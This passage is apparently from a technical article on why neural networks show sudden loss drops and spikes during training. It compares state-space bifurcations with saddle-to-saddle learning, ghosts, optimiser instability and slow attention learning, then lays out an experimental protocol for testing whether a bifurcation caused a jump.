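The LLC is more useful for finding alternatives to a bifurcation. If the fixed points and the sensitivity of the states stay the same across a loss drop, but the LLC differs between the plateaus on either side, the drop probably involved a reorganisation of weights that has little to do with long-run state dynamics. One candidate is saddle-to-saddle learning, in which training moves from one near-stationary point of the loss to the next.

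If a fixed point disappears at the same checkpoint where the local learning coefficient changes, the two observations aren't independent evidence for a bifurcation, because learning a new ability could cause both.

A refined version of the LLC, which Hoogland and colleagues mention as an extension of their work, measures one part of a network at a time. In a Mamba model, researchers could sample only the weights that set the decay rates and step sizes, holding all other weights fixed. A change confined to this part would suggest which layers' memory and closed-loop fixed points to examine more closely, though it might reflect only a longer memory.

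## Which other explanations predict the same jumps?

Networks can also learn or fail suddenly without a bifurcation in their state dynamics. Researchers have traced such jumps to saddle points of the loss, ghosts in the state dynamics, optimiser instability and the slow learning of attention. These explanations predict many of the same measurements as a bifurcation, and more than one of them can be true of the same jump.

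### Saddle-to-saddle learning

A saddle of the loss is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in at least one direction. Gradient descent moves slowly near a saddle because the gradient is small there, so the loss plateaus. As the weights move away, the gradient grows and the loss drops, often until the weights approach another saddle. In saddle-to-saddle learning, the network repeats this process and adds one component of the solution each time.

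This can happen in a state-space layer whose transition eigenvalue never changes. Smékal, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a theory of learning dynamics in deep state space models*, analysed a linear layer with a one-number state, a fixed eigenvalue, and a trainable input weight b and output weight c. The prediction depends on these weights only through their product, p = bc. If the two weights start equal, and we choose units in which the best product is 1, then

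dp/dt = 2p(1 − p),

where t is training time. The saddle is at b = c = 0. If p starts at 0.0001, 81% of the loss remains at t = 3.5 and only 1% at t = 5.7. Starting at 0.00000001 makes the plateau more than twice as long, but the drop still takes about 2.2 units of time.

The loss gradient becomes almost 40 times larger during this drop because the weights grow. The hidden state is proportional to b, so its sensitivity to b stays the same. Measuring the state's sensitivity to the weights would correctly show that the state dynamics had not amplified anything.

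In an ordinary training run, the eigenvalue would change too. Smékal and colleagues did not solve that case, but Bordelon and colleagues found that linear networks learning to integrate develop a slightly leaky line attractor, a direction along which the state barely moves. The state dynamics can therefore gain new structure during this kind of learning, even though the network still has a single stable fixed point.

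Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why many architectures have a series of saddles. They treat a network as a collection of units, which can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. Suppose a small network with linear attention (attention without softmax) has trained until its gradient is zero. Adding a head whose weights are all zero leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero, so the small network's solution is also a stationary point for the larger network. Under mild conditions it is a saddle, because the larger network can reduce the loss by using the extra head.

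Loss drops are separated for different reasons in different architectures. In two-layer linear networks, the data separates them, because the weights for stronger associations grow exponentially faster. If the strongest association is twice as strong as the next and all weights start at about 0.0001, the weights for the weaker one have only reached about 0.01 when those for the stronger one reach 1. In linear attention, the heads grow at different times because their initial weights differ. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) adds that the way a model stores its attention weights matters, because one version of linear attention learns in a single sharp drop, while another passes a series of saddles.

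In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) prove that when the initial weights are small, the network's internal directions line up with those in the data during the initial plateau in the loss. The network then learns the associations from strongest to weakest. With time suitably rescaled, it learns associations of strength 2, 1 and 0.5 at times 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The loss falls in steps when there are a few well-separated strengths, but declines smoothly when there are very many strengths. Language models learn an enormous number of associations, so saddle-to-saddle learning could be common in them without causing many visible jumps.

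The proofs cover simple networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes establishing saddle-to-saddle learning over a whole training run as still an open problem, especially for deeper networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that researchers have not fully established how saddle-to-saddle learning is connected to the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers.

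A saddle can also determine when a real bifurcation happens. Suppose the recurrent weight w of the tanh neuron is the product of two trainable weights that start near zero, and the task requires w = 1.5. Training is slow near the saddle, then w rises quickly and passes the pitchfork bifurcation at w = 1. The new resting states may lower the loss, but the saddle explains why they appeared so suddenly.

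If the weights do not cross a bifurcation in this way, saddle-to-saddle learning predicts that fixed points will move smoothly and transition eigenvalues will stay inside the unit circle. The LLC will usually rise as the network uses more of its weights, as it did in the small compression network described earlier.

### Ghosts

A ghost allows a network to wait without having a fixed point to wait at. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, reduce the dynamics near a ghost to a single number κ, the position along the slow direction. In every other direction the state settles quickly. The speed is lowest at κ = 0, so it has no term proportional to κ, and after rescaling the rule is

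dκ/dt = r + κ².

When r is negative, there are two fixed points, at ±√(−r), which merge in a saddle-node bifurcation at r = 0. When r is positive, there are no fixed points, but a state that starts at κ = 0 takes π/(2√r) time units to escape, which is 16 for r = 0.01 and 157 for r = 0.0001.

Dinc and colleagues trained r on a delayed-activation task, in which the output must be 0 until time T and 1 from T to 2T. The output switches when the state escapes, so the best value is r* = π²/(4T²), or about 0.00025 for T = 100. The loss is the length of time for which the output is wrong:

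| Value of r | Escape time for T = 100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100r* | 10 | 90 |
| 10r* | 32 | 68 |
| r* | 100 | 0 |
| r*/4 | 200 | 100 |
| 0 or below | Never | 100 |

Training from 10r* produces a plateau followed by a sharp drop, because the gradient is 32 times larger just above r* than at 10r*. No bifurcation occurs, because r stays positive. In this idealised model, the bifurcation at r = 0 would not affect the loss anyway, because the output never switches during the trial for any r below r*/4, so the loss is constant there.

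The gradient near r* is also so steep that one step can carry r into the flat region, where the gradient is zero and training stops. This can happen if the learning rate exceeds a critical value, which falls as T⁻⁵.

#### Evidence from trained networks

Dinc and colleagues saw the same pattern in a rank-one network of 100 neurons, whose recurrent weights reduce its dynamics to one variable. The loss dropped sharply as a ghost formed. They searched for fixed points after every epoch and always found exactly one, so the drop did not involve creating any, and the ghost accounts for the sudden learning in this network. At a higher learning rate, a saddle-node bifurcation made learning fail suddenly, leaving the network stuck with a wrong output and almost no gradient.

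On harder tasks, both mechanisms can contribute to learning. In delayed cue discrimination, a network has to store which of two cues it received and report it after a delay. A rank-two network learned this task in two sharp drops in loss. During the first drop, it went through a bifurcation and gained two attractors, one for each answer, but it answered too early. During the second, it formed two ghosts, which delayed the answers.

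The evidence from full-rank networks is less clear. One that learned the same task gained two fixed points during its steepest drop, and its ghost appeared later, while the loss was declining gradually. Another, trained to compare two cues, had formed a ghost by epoch 1,001 and gained fixed points afterwards. Full-rank networks therefore use ghosts too, but the rank-one network remains the best example of a sudden drop without new fixed points.

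#### Slow points or limit cycles

In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained more than 35,000 recurrent networks on delayed cue discrimination to find out which mechanisms they learn. Some networks developed a slow-point manifold, which extends the idea of a ghost to a line or surface of slow states. Others developed a limit cycle, a closed orbit that nearby states approach. Limit cycles were favoured by longer delays, higher learning rates and a requirement that the network return to zero output after its answer.

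Their reduced models suggest why. Doubling a long delay lowers the highest workable learning rate by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points, but only by a factor of 4 to 8 for a limit cycle. In the trained networks, doubling the delay lowered this rate by a factor of about 5, or about 3 when the output had to return to zero.

The study classified the mechanisms in trained networks but did not date their loss jumps. Its examples still show how easily an analyst could assign a jump to the wrong mechanism. In one rank-two network, a slow-point manifold formed after the first drop in the loss, and a limit cycle replaced it later in training. Comparing a checkpoint from before the drop with the final one would reveal a new limit cycle, although the cycle did not cause the drop. The learning rate is another difficulty, because lowering it to make the optimiser more stable could also change which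 memory mechanism the network learns.

#### What a ghost looks like in the measurements

A stack of stable linear state-space layers cannot have a ghost while it reads a given text, because ghosts are left by saddle-node bifurcations and the stack has none. Its closed-loop map can have a ghost, as can a nonlinear recurrent network. In these systems, a ghost and a nearby saddle-node bifurcation look almost the same along a trajectory, so only a strict search for fixed points can distinguish them.

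The ghost theory makes no general prediction about the LLC. In the one-parameter model, the LLC is 0 in the flat region and 1 at r*, where the loss has a V-shaped minimum. A smoother output would change the value at r*.

### Instability of the optimiser

When the curvature λ along a direction exceeds 2/η, the optimiser's update becomes unstable in that direction, and the weights swing across the valley in the loss by growing amounts.

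What happens above the stability threshold depends on the shape of the valley. For example, the loss (w² − 1)²/4 has a minimum at w = 1 with curvature 2, so the threshold is a learning rate of 1. At a learning rate of 1.1, the weight settles into alternating between 1.12 and 0.81, and the loss alternates between 0.015 and 0.028. This period-2 oscillation arises from a flip bifurcation. Farid found that the oscillation becomes a four-step cycle at a learning rate of about 1.24, and found no cycle of 64 steps or fewer above about 1.31.

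*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) extends this analysis to networks whose many equally good minima form a surface in weight space. When λ reaches 2/η, the weights go through a flip bifurcation and oscillate across the surface. This oscillation makes them drift along the surface towards lower curvature. If the oscillation stays bounded, the drift can bring training back to a stable region.

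A quantity called the first Lyapunov coefficient, which is not a Lyapunov exponent, determines whether a stable oscillation exists. For a loss with one weight, it has the same sign as

3L₃² − L₂L₄,

where L₂, L₃ and L₄ are the second, third and fourth derivatives at the minimum. For (w² − 1)²/4 the result is 3 × 36 − 2 × 6 = 96, so there is a stable oscillation just above the threshold. For w²/2 + w⁴ it is −24, and there is none. Gan proves that if the coefficient is positive and the curvature changes along the surface, gradient descent converges from nearby weights even when the learning rate is exactly at the threshold.

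#### A spike with only two weights

The same instability can make the loss spike and recover. Farid shows this with two weights whose product should equal 1, much like b and c in the saddle example. The curvature across the valley of solutions is w₁² + w₂², which is larger where the weights are unequal. Farid starts near w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.4 with a learning rate of 0.95. The curvature there is 2.74, above the threshold of 2.11, and the loss rises from 0.064 to 0.66 within two steps. But the swings also carry the weights to a flatter part of the valley, where they settle at a curvature of 2.01 and the loss falls again.

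This model has no input sequence and no hidden state, so a bifurcation of state dynamics cannot cause its loss spikes. Farid leaves open whether the spikes in large training runs have the same cause.

#### Measurements in a one-block transformer

Farid also trained a transformer with one block and two attention heads, using plain gradient descent on the full dataset. Farid tested 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4, with three random seeds. In the 144 runs that trained successfully, the highest curvature ended at 1.00 to 1.21 times the threshold, with a median of 1.07. At learning rates below 0.05, the loss alternated almost perfectly from one step to the next. The oscillation became less regular at higher learning rates, and none of the runs settled at a fixed set of weights.

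If a network spends most of its training at the edge of stability, we learn little about the cause of a jump by finding the network there during the jump. Training also need not diverge when curvature exceeds the threshold of 2/η. In 26 runs that Farid examined more closely, two to six directions had curvature above 2/η at every step examined, but the average curvature along the optimiser's steps was within 0.2% of the threshold.

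These measurements also show a limit of Gan's theorem, which assumes that a single direction has the highest curvature and that this curvature is exactly at the threshold. In the transformer, several directions had curvature above the threshold, and their ranking changed from step to step. Large models are even further from the theorem's setting because they usually train with Adam on small random batches.

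The flip bifurcation at the edge of stability is a true bifurcation of the weight dynamics, but the number and stability of the hidden state's fixed points may not change while it happens. The hidden state can also bifurcate while the optimiser remains stable.

Widely spaced checkpoints can hide this instability. In a period-2 oscillation, checkpoints saved every 250 steps all fall on the same side of the swing. Checkpoints one step apart would show the transition eigenvalues and fixed points moving back and forth. If the hidden-state dynamics are already close to their own bifurcation, these swings could carry them across it and back.

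The LLC itself need not respond when the curvature crosses 2/η, although a strongly localised estimate may.

### Slow learning of attention

In a transformer, a sudden drop in loss can follow a long period in which the model gradually learns which positions to attend to. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied this mainly with a moving-window sum, a task in which the model reads 16 random numbers, copies the first, and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. If the inputs begin 3, 9, 12, the correct outputs begin 3, 12, 4. The transformer had one layer with a single linear-attention head. It received new examples at every step, so it could not improve by memorising old ones.

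The model soon learned to copy the first number, but the loss then plateaued. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that fell on the inputs needed for each answer. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely changed. The model also tended to repeat itself during the plateau. By about step 50, roughly 80% of its outputs matched the next output, and the internal vectors at different output positions were nearly parallel.

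#### Changing attention directly

Gopalani and Hu then changed the model's attention during training. Multiplying the attention on the correct inputs by 10 from the start made the model learn faster, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. Boosting attention from step 25, 50 or 75 also sped up learning.

In another experiment, they froze the embeddings and attention weights from a fully trained model and trained the other layers from scratch. The plateau disappeared. It remained when they instead supplied the trained feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. This comparison matters because we might expect any part of a trained model to help. On this task, learning attention was the main bottleneck.

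The experiments do not explain why attention was slow to learn. A saddle is one possible explanation, because the effect of an attention head depends on products of several weight matrices. But Gopalani and Hu point out that existing saddle-to-saddle results for transformers rely on restrictive assumptions, such as extremely small initial weights.

#### Checks in Pythia and OLMo

Gopalani and Hu looked for similar behaviour in early checkpoints of larger language models. They asked four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, 100 science questions and had them generate eight tokens for each. The average cosine similarity between the internal vectors at different positions, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, started between 0.4 and 0.65. It rose above 0.9 within a few training steps, and many answers consisted of one repeated token. In OLMo-2 7B, the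 similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600.

Repetition and nearly parallel vectors also occur early in the training of real language models. Gopalani and Hu did not track or change attention in these models, so their results do not show that slow attention learning causes loss jumps there.

A closed-loop analysis of the moving-window model would find repetition loops on the plateau and fewer of them after the drop. That timing would fit a bifurcation explanation, but the attention experiments suggest that the loops are a by-product of incomplete learning.

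#### Plateaus with a different bottleneck

Attention is not the bottleneck in every transformer. In *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models to label images using examples in the same sequence. Each image had six properties, such as object colour and shape, one of which determined the label. The model had to recognise the new image's properties and work out from the examples which one mattered.

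On the harder version of the task, the model got better at working out the relevant property, but its representations of the properties became worse than they were at the start. Across difficulty levels, models with poorer representations of the properties had longer plateaus. Three methods of improving these representations shortened the plateaus, which is evidence that poor representations lengthen them. In Gopalani and Hu's task, by contrast, the feed-forward layer made little difference to the plateau, so the bottleneck probably depends on the task.

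#### Induction heads as a test case

Induction heads are a useful standard test for these explanations because researchers know what the heads do and can measure their progress. If a text contains "red fox", an induction head helps the model predict "fox" the next time "red" appears. An earlier head marks each token with the token before it, which lets the induction head find the token that followed the previous "red".

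Fu and colleagues report that Olsson and colleagues (2022) linked the formation of induction heads to a sudden improvement in in-context learning. But each head may change gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a controlled experiment by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many heads slowly developed induction-like behaviour. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and together they produced a sharp transition.

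Suppose the correct token competes with 999 others that all have the same score, and ten heads contribute equally to its lead over them. The correct token has a probability of 5% when each head contributes 0.4, 52% at 0.7 and 96% at 1. The model's accuracy would therefore rise suddenly, but its loss would fall much more evenly, from 6.9 without the heads to 3.0, 0.65 and 0.04 at those three values.

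A plateau in the loss needs something more, such as two parts that work only in combination. If the previous-token head and the induction head have each reached 10% of their final strength, and their effects multiply, the pair has only 1% of its final effect. When both reach 50%, the pair reaches 25%. The same multiplication creates the saddle in the two-weight example. But induction heads do not always produce a visible jump. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, they formed without a separate plateau.

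An ordinary transformer has no recurrent state, so a bifurcation of such a state cannot explain a loss drop that accompanies induction heads. If a state-space model shows a similar drop on the same repeated text, an explanation that works for both models deserves at least as much attention as one based on recurrence.

### Comparing the predicted readings

Whether the loss drops or spikes narrows the possible explanations. Saddle-to-saddle learning and slow attention learning explain drops but not spikes, while optimiser instability mainly explains spikes. State bifurcations can accompany either. A ghost can also form during a drop and then leave the network close to a bifurcation that makes it fail.

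If two mechanisms share a letter in a column of the table below, that column's measurement cannot reliably distinguish them. The transition-eigenvalue column refers to current state-space designs that keep their eigenvalues inside the unit circle. In these models, a state bifurcation or a ghost can occur only in the closed-loop map or in a nonlinear recurrent layer.

| Mechanism | Transition eigenvalues | Fixed points | Jacobians along trajectories | LLC |
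|---|---|---|---|---|
| State bifurcation | Stay inside the unit circle (A) | Appear, disappear or change stability (B) | Exponent near zero and high weight sensitivity at many bifurcations (D) | May or may not change (F) |
| Saddle-to-saddle learning | Stay still or move inside the circle (A) | Move smoothly (C) | No peak in state sensitivity required (E) | Usually rises (F) |
| Ghost | Stay inside the circle (A) | A slow point, but no fixed point there | Exponent near zero and high weight sensitivity (D) | No general prediction (F) |
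| Optimiser instability | Swing between steps, which sparse checkpoints can miss (A) | Usually swing without changing type, which sparse checkpoints can miss (C) | No peak in state sensitivity required (E) | May or may not change; unreliable during a spike (F) |
| Slow attention learning | None in an ordinary transformer | Closed-loop repetition may disappear as a by-product (B) | Only layer Jacobians and token-vector sensitivity; no peak required (E) | Can rise or fall (F) |

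## What experiment would show that a bifurcation caused the jump?

Several mechanisms can leave the same readings in a series of checkpoints, so measurement alone cannot settle what caused a jump. An experiment has to change whether the bifurcation happens, and then see what the loss does. The order of the work also matters, because an analyst who already knows where the jump is can usually find something in the dynamics nearby. A sound order is:

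1. Write down the map, the inputs and the kind of event that would count.
2. Train several seeds, log the loss at every step, and save everything needed to resume training.
3. Go back to a checkpoint before each jump and rerun, saving densely.
4. Search the saved checkpoints for events without seeing the loss.
5. Compare the timing of events and jumps across seeds, and test predictions about which losses change.
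6. Block the event or bring it forward, and train again.

### Choosing the map and the inputs

The written claim should be specific enough that measurements could show it is false. An example is "Under a blank input, the closed-loop map gains a pair of fixed points no more than ten steps before the loss on recall questions drops," which specifies the map, the input, the event, the time window and the loss. Researchers can explore with one pilot seed to choose these details, then leave them unchanged for the other seeds.

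The map should be one that training runs, since only such a map can affect the loss directly. A model's design may also rule out certain events before anyone trains it. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, describe a 7-billion-parameter language model in which a quarter of the layers use attention and the rest are gated DeltaNet layers. A gated DeltaNet layer updates its state, a matrix S, by

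S′ = αS(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ.

The layer computes the vectors k and v and the numbers α and β from the token. The vector k has length 1, and α and β lie between 0 and 1. The transition matrix has eigenvalue α(1 − 2β) along k and α in every direction orthogonal to k. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, for example, the eigenvalues are −0.76 and 0.95. They stay within the unit circle whatever the weights are, so a search of these layers for an eigenvalue crossing the circle would find none at any checkpoint.

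### What public checkpoints can show

Most public checkpoints are too far apart for this experiment. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) saved each model at step 0, at every power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. A four-step spike at a random point after step 1,000 has a 0.4% chance of including a saved step.

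Longer jumps are also hard to resolve. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that Adam's running averages cover only tens of steps, so the difference between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart combines many separate updates. If a fixed point disappears and the loss drops between the same two checkpoints, they do not show which happened first.

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI have similar checkpoint schedules. In *Stage clarifications*, a Hugging Face discussion, Neelectric listed the OLMo 2 7B checkpoints and found most were 1,000 steps apart, with a few extra ones early on and several missing later. The reply was that there was no strict interval. For Olmo 3, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints from a first training stage of 1,413,814 steps, including some spaced 1,000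 steps apart at the beginning and end of the stage.

Recurrent models offer less choice. The model card for the Allen Institute for AI's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* explains how to list and load the pretraining checkpoints but does not give their spacing. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, a model of RWKV (another recurrent design) and a Pythia transformer with six seeds each, but for only 4,000 steps.

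| Model | Type | Length of run | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Transformer | 143,000 steps | Powers of two to 512, then every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo 2 7B | Transformer | 928,646 steps | Mostly every 1,000 steps, with gaps |
| Olmo 3 | Transformer | 1,413,814 steps | Every 1,000 steps in at least some stretches |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | Hybrid | 5.5 trillion tokens | Spacing not stated on the model card |
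| Mamba 130M | State-space model | 4,000 steps | Analysed at steps 10, 20, 40 and so on to 2,560, then 4,000 |

These checkpoints can still help researchers decide which part of a run to repeat. So can loss logs, which can reveal a jump that began and ended between two checkpoints. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) lists public training-loss logs for five Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but none for the two smaller sizes.

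### Rerunning the jump

Resuming a run requires the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators, as well as the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports an example of why the averages matter. The "weight-seed" versions of Pythia-160M are described as starting from different random weights and reading the same data in the same order, but by step 1 their weights were identical to the original model's. The main remaining difference was in Adam's averages, which still contained one gradient computed at the discarded weights. By the end of training, these runs were about as far from the original as runs that had read the data in a different order.

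Restoring everything may not reproduce the run either. Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M from its original weights. They used the same data order and an older version of the training software that matched the released models, but trained on 8 GPUs instead of 32. They were studying how a preference passes from one model to another through the first model's outputs. Preferences passed between this copy and the original only about as strongly as between models trained on the data in different orders. The Allen Institute for AI also warns that *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a rerun with checkpoints every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps, is not identical to the original run.

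The jump may happen earlier or later in a rerun than in the original run, so the loss and the fixed points should come from the same rerun. Repeating the rerun a few times without intervention shows how much the timing of the jump varies on its own.

Storage limits how often researchers can save checkpoints. In 32-bit precision, the weights and Adam's two averages take up 36 MB for a model with 3 million parameters, so saving them at every step for 2,000 steps takes 72 GB. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a single checkpoint takes 84 GB. The search for events needs only the weights, so researchers can reduce storage by saving the weights at every step and the full training state less often.

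### Searching without seeing the loss

The dense checkpoints should come from stretches of training without a jump as well as from around the jumps. A colleague can label each stretch with a code so that the person running the search does not know which ones contain jumps. The search settings should be the same for every stretch.

A search that finds no bifurcation is only informative if the search can detect one. This can be tested on the networks in which Hazelden and Shea-Brown planted bifurcations, because the type and location of each one are known. A closer test is to edit the weights of the model under study until one of its fixed points loses stability, then mix the edited checkpoints in with the others and see whether the search finds them.

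If five jumps each have a real event, a search that finds 80% of the planted events has about a 0.03% chance of missing all five real ones, and a search that finds 50% has about a 3% chance. These figures assume that the misses are independent, but a search that always starts from the same state may miss the same type of event every time. The planted events should therefore resemble the claimed event.

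The opposite error, reporting an event that did not happen, is easier to measure. Two searches of the same checkpoint from different random starts should find the same fixed points, so any differences show how often the method makes this error.

### How often would an event match by chance?

Suppose a search of a run with Pythia's 143 intervals finds 20 events, and an event counts as a match if it falls in the same interval as the jump or in either neighbouring one. If the events are spread at random, each has a 3 in 143 chance of matching. The chance of at least one match is

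1 − (140/143)²⁰ ≈ 0.35.

One match is therefore weak evidence. In five independent seeds, the chance of a match in every seed is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%.

This result depends heavily on choices that are easy to make after seeing the data. If the analyst allows three intervals on either side of the jump instead of one, the chance of a match rises to 63% in one seed and 10% in all five. The analyst therefore has to state the window in advance.

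Events may also cluster early in training, when the weights change quickly. If 15 of the 20 events fall at random within the first 20 intervals and the jump is in the middle of that period, the chance of a match is 91% in one seed and 63% in all five. One remedy is to compare each seed's events with the jumps in the other seeds. There are 120 ways to pair five sets of events with five jumps, so the correct pairing has a 1 in 120 probability of giving the closest match by chance. This test works only if the jumps happen at clearly different times in different seeds.

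Saving checkpoints more often makes each match more informative. With checkpoints every ten steps, at least one of the same 20 randomly spread events would fall within one interval of a given jump only about 0.4% of the time. However, a denser search may find many more events, including pairs that cancel each other within a few hundred steps. The number of matches expected by chance should therefore be estimated from equally dense searches of the stretches without a jump.

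The seeds also have to be independent. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds for each of five model sizes, all with 154 checkpoints. The weight-seed runs that Tang and colleagues examined are not independent, because they start from the same weights and read the same data in the same order. The ordinary numbered seeds that they checked start from different weights.

### Predicting which losses change

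A bifurcation explanation should also predict which losses will rise or fall. Researchers can use Hazelden and Shea-Brown's theory to calculate these predictions from a checkpoint just before the event. A loss that does not depend on movement along the critical direction should barely change.

Correctly predicting loss changes from gradients is only weak evidence for a bifurcation. If gₘ is the gradient of the loss on one type of text and Δθ is a small change in the weights, that loss changes by about gₘ · Δθ, so most of these predictions will be correct whether or not a bifurcation occurs.

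The more informative test measures how much of this predicted change comes from the critical direction. Researchers can split the step's effect on the hidden states into the part along that direction and the remainder, then predict each loss change from each part alone. If the critical part predicts the large changes and the remainder predicts little, the bifurcation is closely connected to the jump. If the predictions are just as good without the critical part, the bifurcation probably had little to do with the loss.

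### Blocking the event

The most direct intervention is to prevent the crossing with a constraint. In the one-state closed-loop example, h′ = λh + b·tanh(ch) with λ fixed at 0.9, the multiplier at zero is 0.98 when b = 0.2 and c = 0.4. The training program can compute this multiplier after every step and, whenever it exceeds a cap such as 0.99, remove the part of the step that raised it.

Preventing new fixed points from appearing elsewhere is harder, because they have no multipliers to constrain until they exist. The constraint can instead keep the state's speed above a minimum in the ghost, the slow region that forms just before a saddle-node bifurcation. If the jump still happens, the ghost may have been enough to cause it.

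An experiment that blocks the bifurcation with a constraint proves little if the constraint also slows learning. Suppose the loss normally drops at step 10,000 and the constraint halves the speed of all learning. The drop would then come at step 20,000, and if the run ended at step 15,000, we could wrongly conclude that blocking the bifurcation had removed the drop. Generalised teacher forcing and the low-rank corrections that Hazelden and Shea-Brown tried have a related problem because they also change training in ways unrelated to the bifurcation.

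Four further runs can help separate the effects:

- A sham constraint removes an equally long part of each step, but in a direction that leaves the multiplier unchanged. If the jump disappears here too, the crossing was probably not what mattered.
- A slower run without the constraint uses a learning rate that makes the other losses fall at the same speed as in the constrained run.
- A longer constrained run shows whether the jump is absent or only late.
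- A release run removes the constraint after the usual time of the jump. If the crossing was the only thing missing, the event and the jump should soon follow.

Varying the cap also helps, because over a finite sequence a multiplier of 0.999 may do almost everything that a multiplier of 1.001 can. If a cap of 0.9 removes the jump and a cap of 0.999 does not, the jump required a long memory but not a bifurcation.

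### Inducing the event and branching a run

The reverse intervention is to edit the weights so that the bifurcation happens early. In the same example, the smallest edit that takes the multiplier from 0.98 to 1 raises b by about 0.04 and c by about 0.02. An equally large edit that raises b by 0.02 and lowers c by 0.04 can serve as a control, because it leaves the multiplier at about 0.98. If only the first edit brings the jump forward, the multiplier reaching 1 probably matters.

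But the first edit may simply have moved the weights closer to a good solution. To test this, a second edit can move the weights equally far towards their values after the jump, without the multiplier reaching 1. If this edit also makes the jump happen earlier, the early crossing was not the reason.

A branched run combines the advantages of both interventions. Researchers restore the complete training state from just before the event and start two copies with the same batches in the same order. They let one continue normally and apply the constraint to the other just long enough to prevent the crossing. The copies share the same history, so a difference in the next few hundred steps is easier to interpret than a difference between two complete runs.

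Even these copies may drift apart for unrelated reasons, as the weight-seed runs did after a single altered gradient. Running several branches with sham constraints will show how much the timing of the jump varies. If it varies by 200 steps, a delay of 100 steps in the blocked branch is not evidence that the constraint had an effect. The curvature of the loss should also be recorded in every branch, because the constraint might have affected the jump by keeping the optimiser below its stability threshold.

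### What would confirm or refute the claim

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| No event at the jump, although the search finds planted events like it | Refutes the claim for that jump and that map |
| Events are as common in stretches without a jump | The match in timing is not evidence, and such events are not enough to cause a jump |
| An event precedes or accompanies the jump in every seed, and few occur elsewhere | Supports the claim, but one change in the weights could have caused both |
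| The critical direction predicts which losses rise and fall, and the other directions do not | Supports a causal link between the event and the loss |
| The jump still happens on time when the event is blocked | Refutes the claim that the event was necessary |
| The jump disappears under both the real constraint and the sham | Undecided |
| The jump disappears or waits only when the event is blocked, and comes early when the event does | Strongly supports the claim |

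To confirm that a bifurcation caused a jump, an experiment must show that the stated map has a bifurcation, that its timing is consistent with the jump, that the predictions about the losses are correct, and that the jump moves or disappears with the bifurcation. A single well-tested failure is enough to reject the claim about that jump, although bifurcations may still cause other jumps. Finding many bifurcations without jumps would show that bifurcations do not generally produce jumps, but a particular bifurcation may still have a large effect because it happens at states the model often reaches on the data.

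The hardest result to interpret is a jump that still occurs in the blocked run, but much later. The model may have found another solution, such as a ghost instead of a pair of fixed points. In that case, the bifurcation could have caused the original jump even though the model could also learn without it. Comparing the fixed points in the two trained models would show whether they had learned the same solution.

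### A small state-space model on a memory task

The one-state example can be turned into a memory task. A cue sets the state to +1 or −1, every later step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model must report the cue's sign at the end. The model receives its own last output as input during both training and testing, so training runs the closed-loop map.

It can learn the task in two ways. One is to move the transition eigenvalue λ towards 1 and rely on a memory that fades slowly. The other is to strengthen the feedback until the closed loop has two stable states. The equations give the following accuracies:

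| Type of memory | Correct after 100 steps | Correct after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fading, λ = 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| Fading, λ = 0.99 | 71% | 50% |
| Fading, λ = 0.999 | 83% | 57% |
| Fading, λ = 0.9999 | 84% | 62% |
| Two stable states (λ = 0.9, b = 0.2, c = 2) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With a delay of 100 steps, the model could improve from 50% to 83% without a bifurcation. A delay of 1,000 steps is better for the experiment because a fading memory then improves the model only slightly.

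The main drop in the loss should also come some time after the crossing, because the two stable states have to move further apart before the memory becomes reliable. With λ = 0.9 and b = 0.2, these states appear at c = 0.5, but even at c = 0.6 the noise moves the state between them so often that accuracy after 1,000 steps would be only about 60%. A pilot run can measure the delay so that the written claim allows for it.

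In a trained model with biases, the search should start from the two stable states at a late checkpoint and trace them back through earlier checkpoints to find where they appeared. If they appeared before the drop in all five seeds, the researchers then keep both λ and the multiplier at zero from exceeding 0.999. They also keep the speed above a minimum everywhere away from zero, so that no new pair of fixed points can appear there. If these models stay near 57% while the sham models reach nearly 100%, and if inducing the two states early makes the drop happen earlier, a bifurcation caused the drop in this small model.

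If the model does not receive its own output, the first row of the decision table applies without a search. A stable linear layer cannot gain a second fixed point, so any drop must have another cause. A Mamba layer would also make the experiment harder to interpret, because it could learn to ignore small inputs as noise. A layer with fixed transition eigenvalues, such as the LRU, avoids this problem.

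### A two-layer transformer forming induction heads

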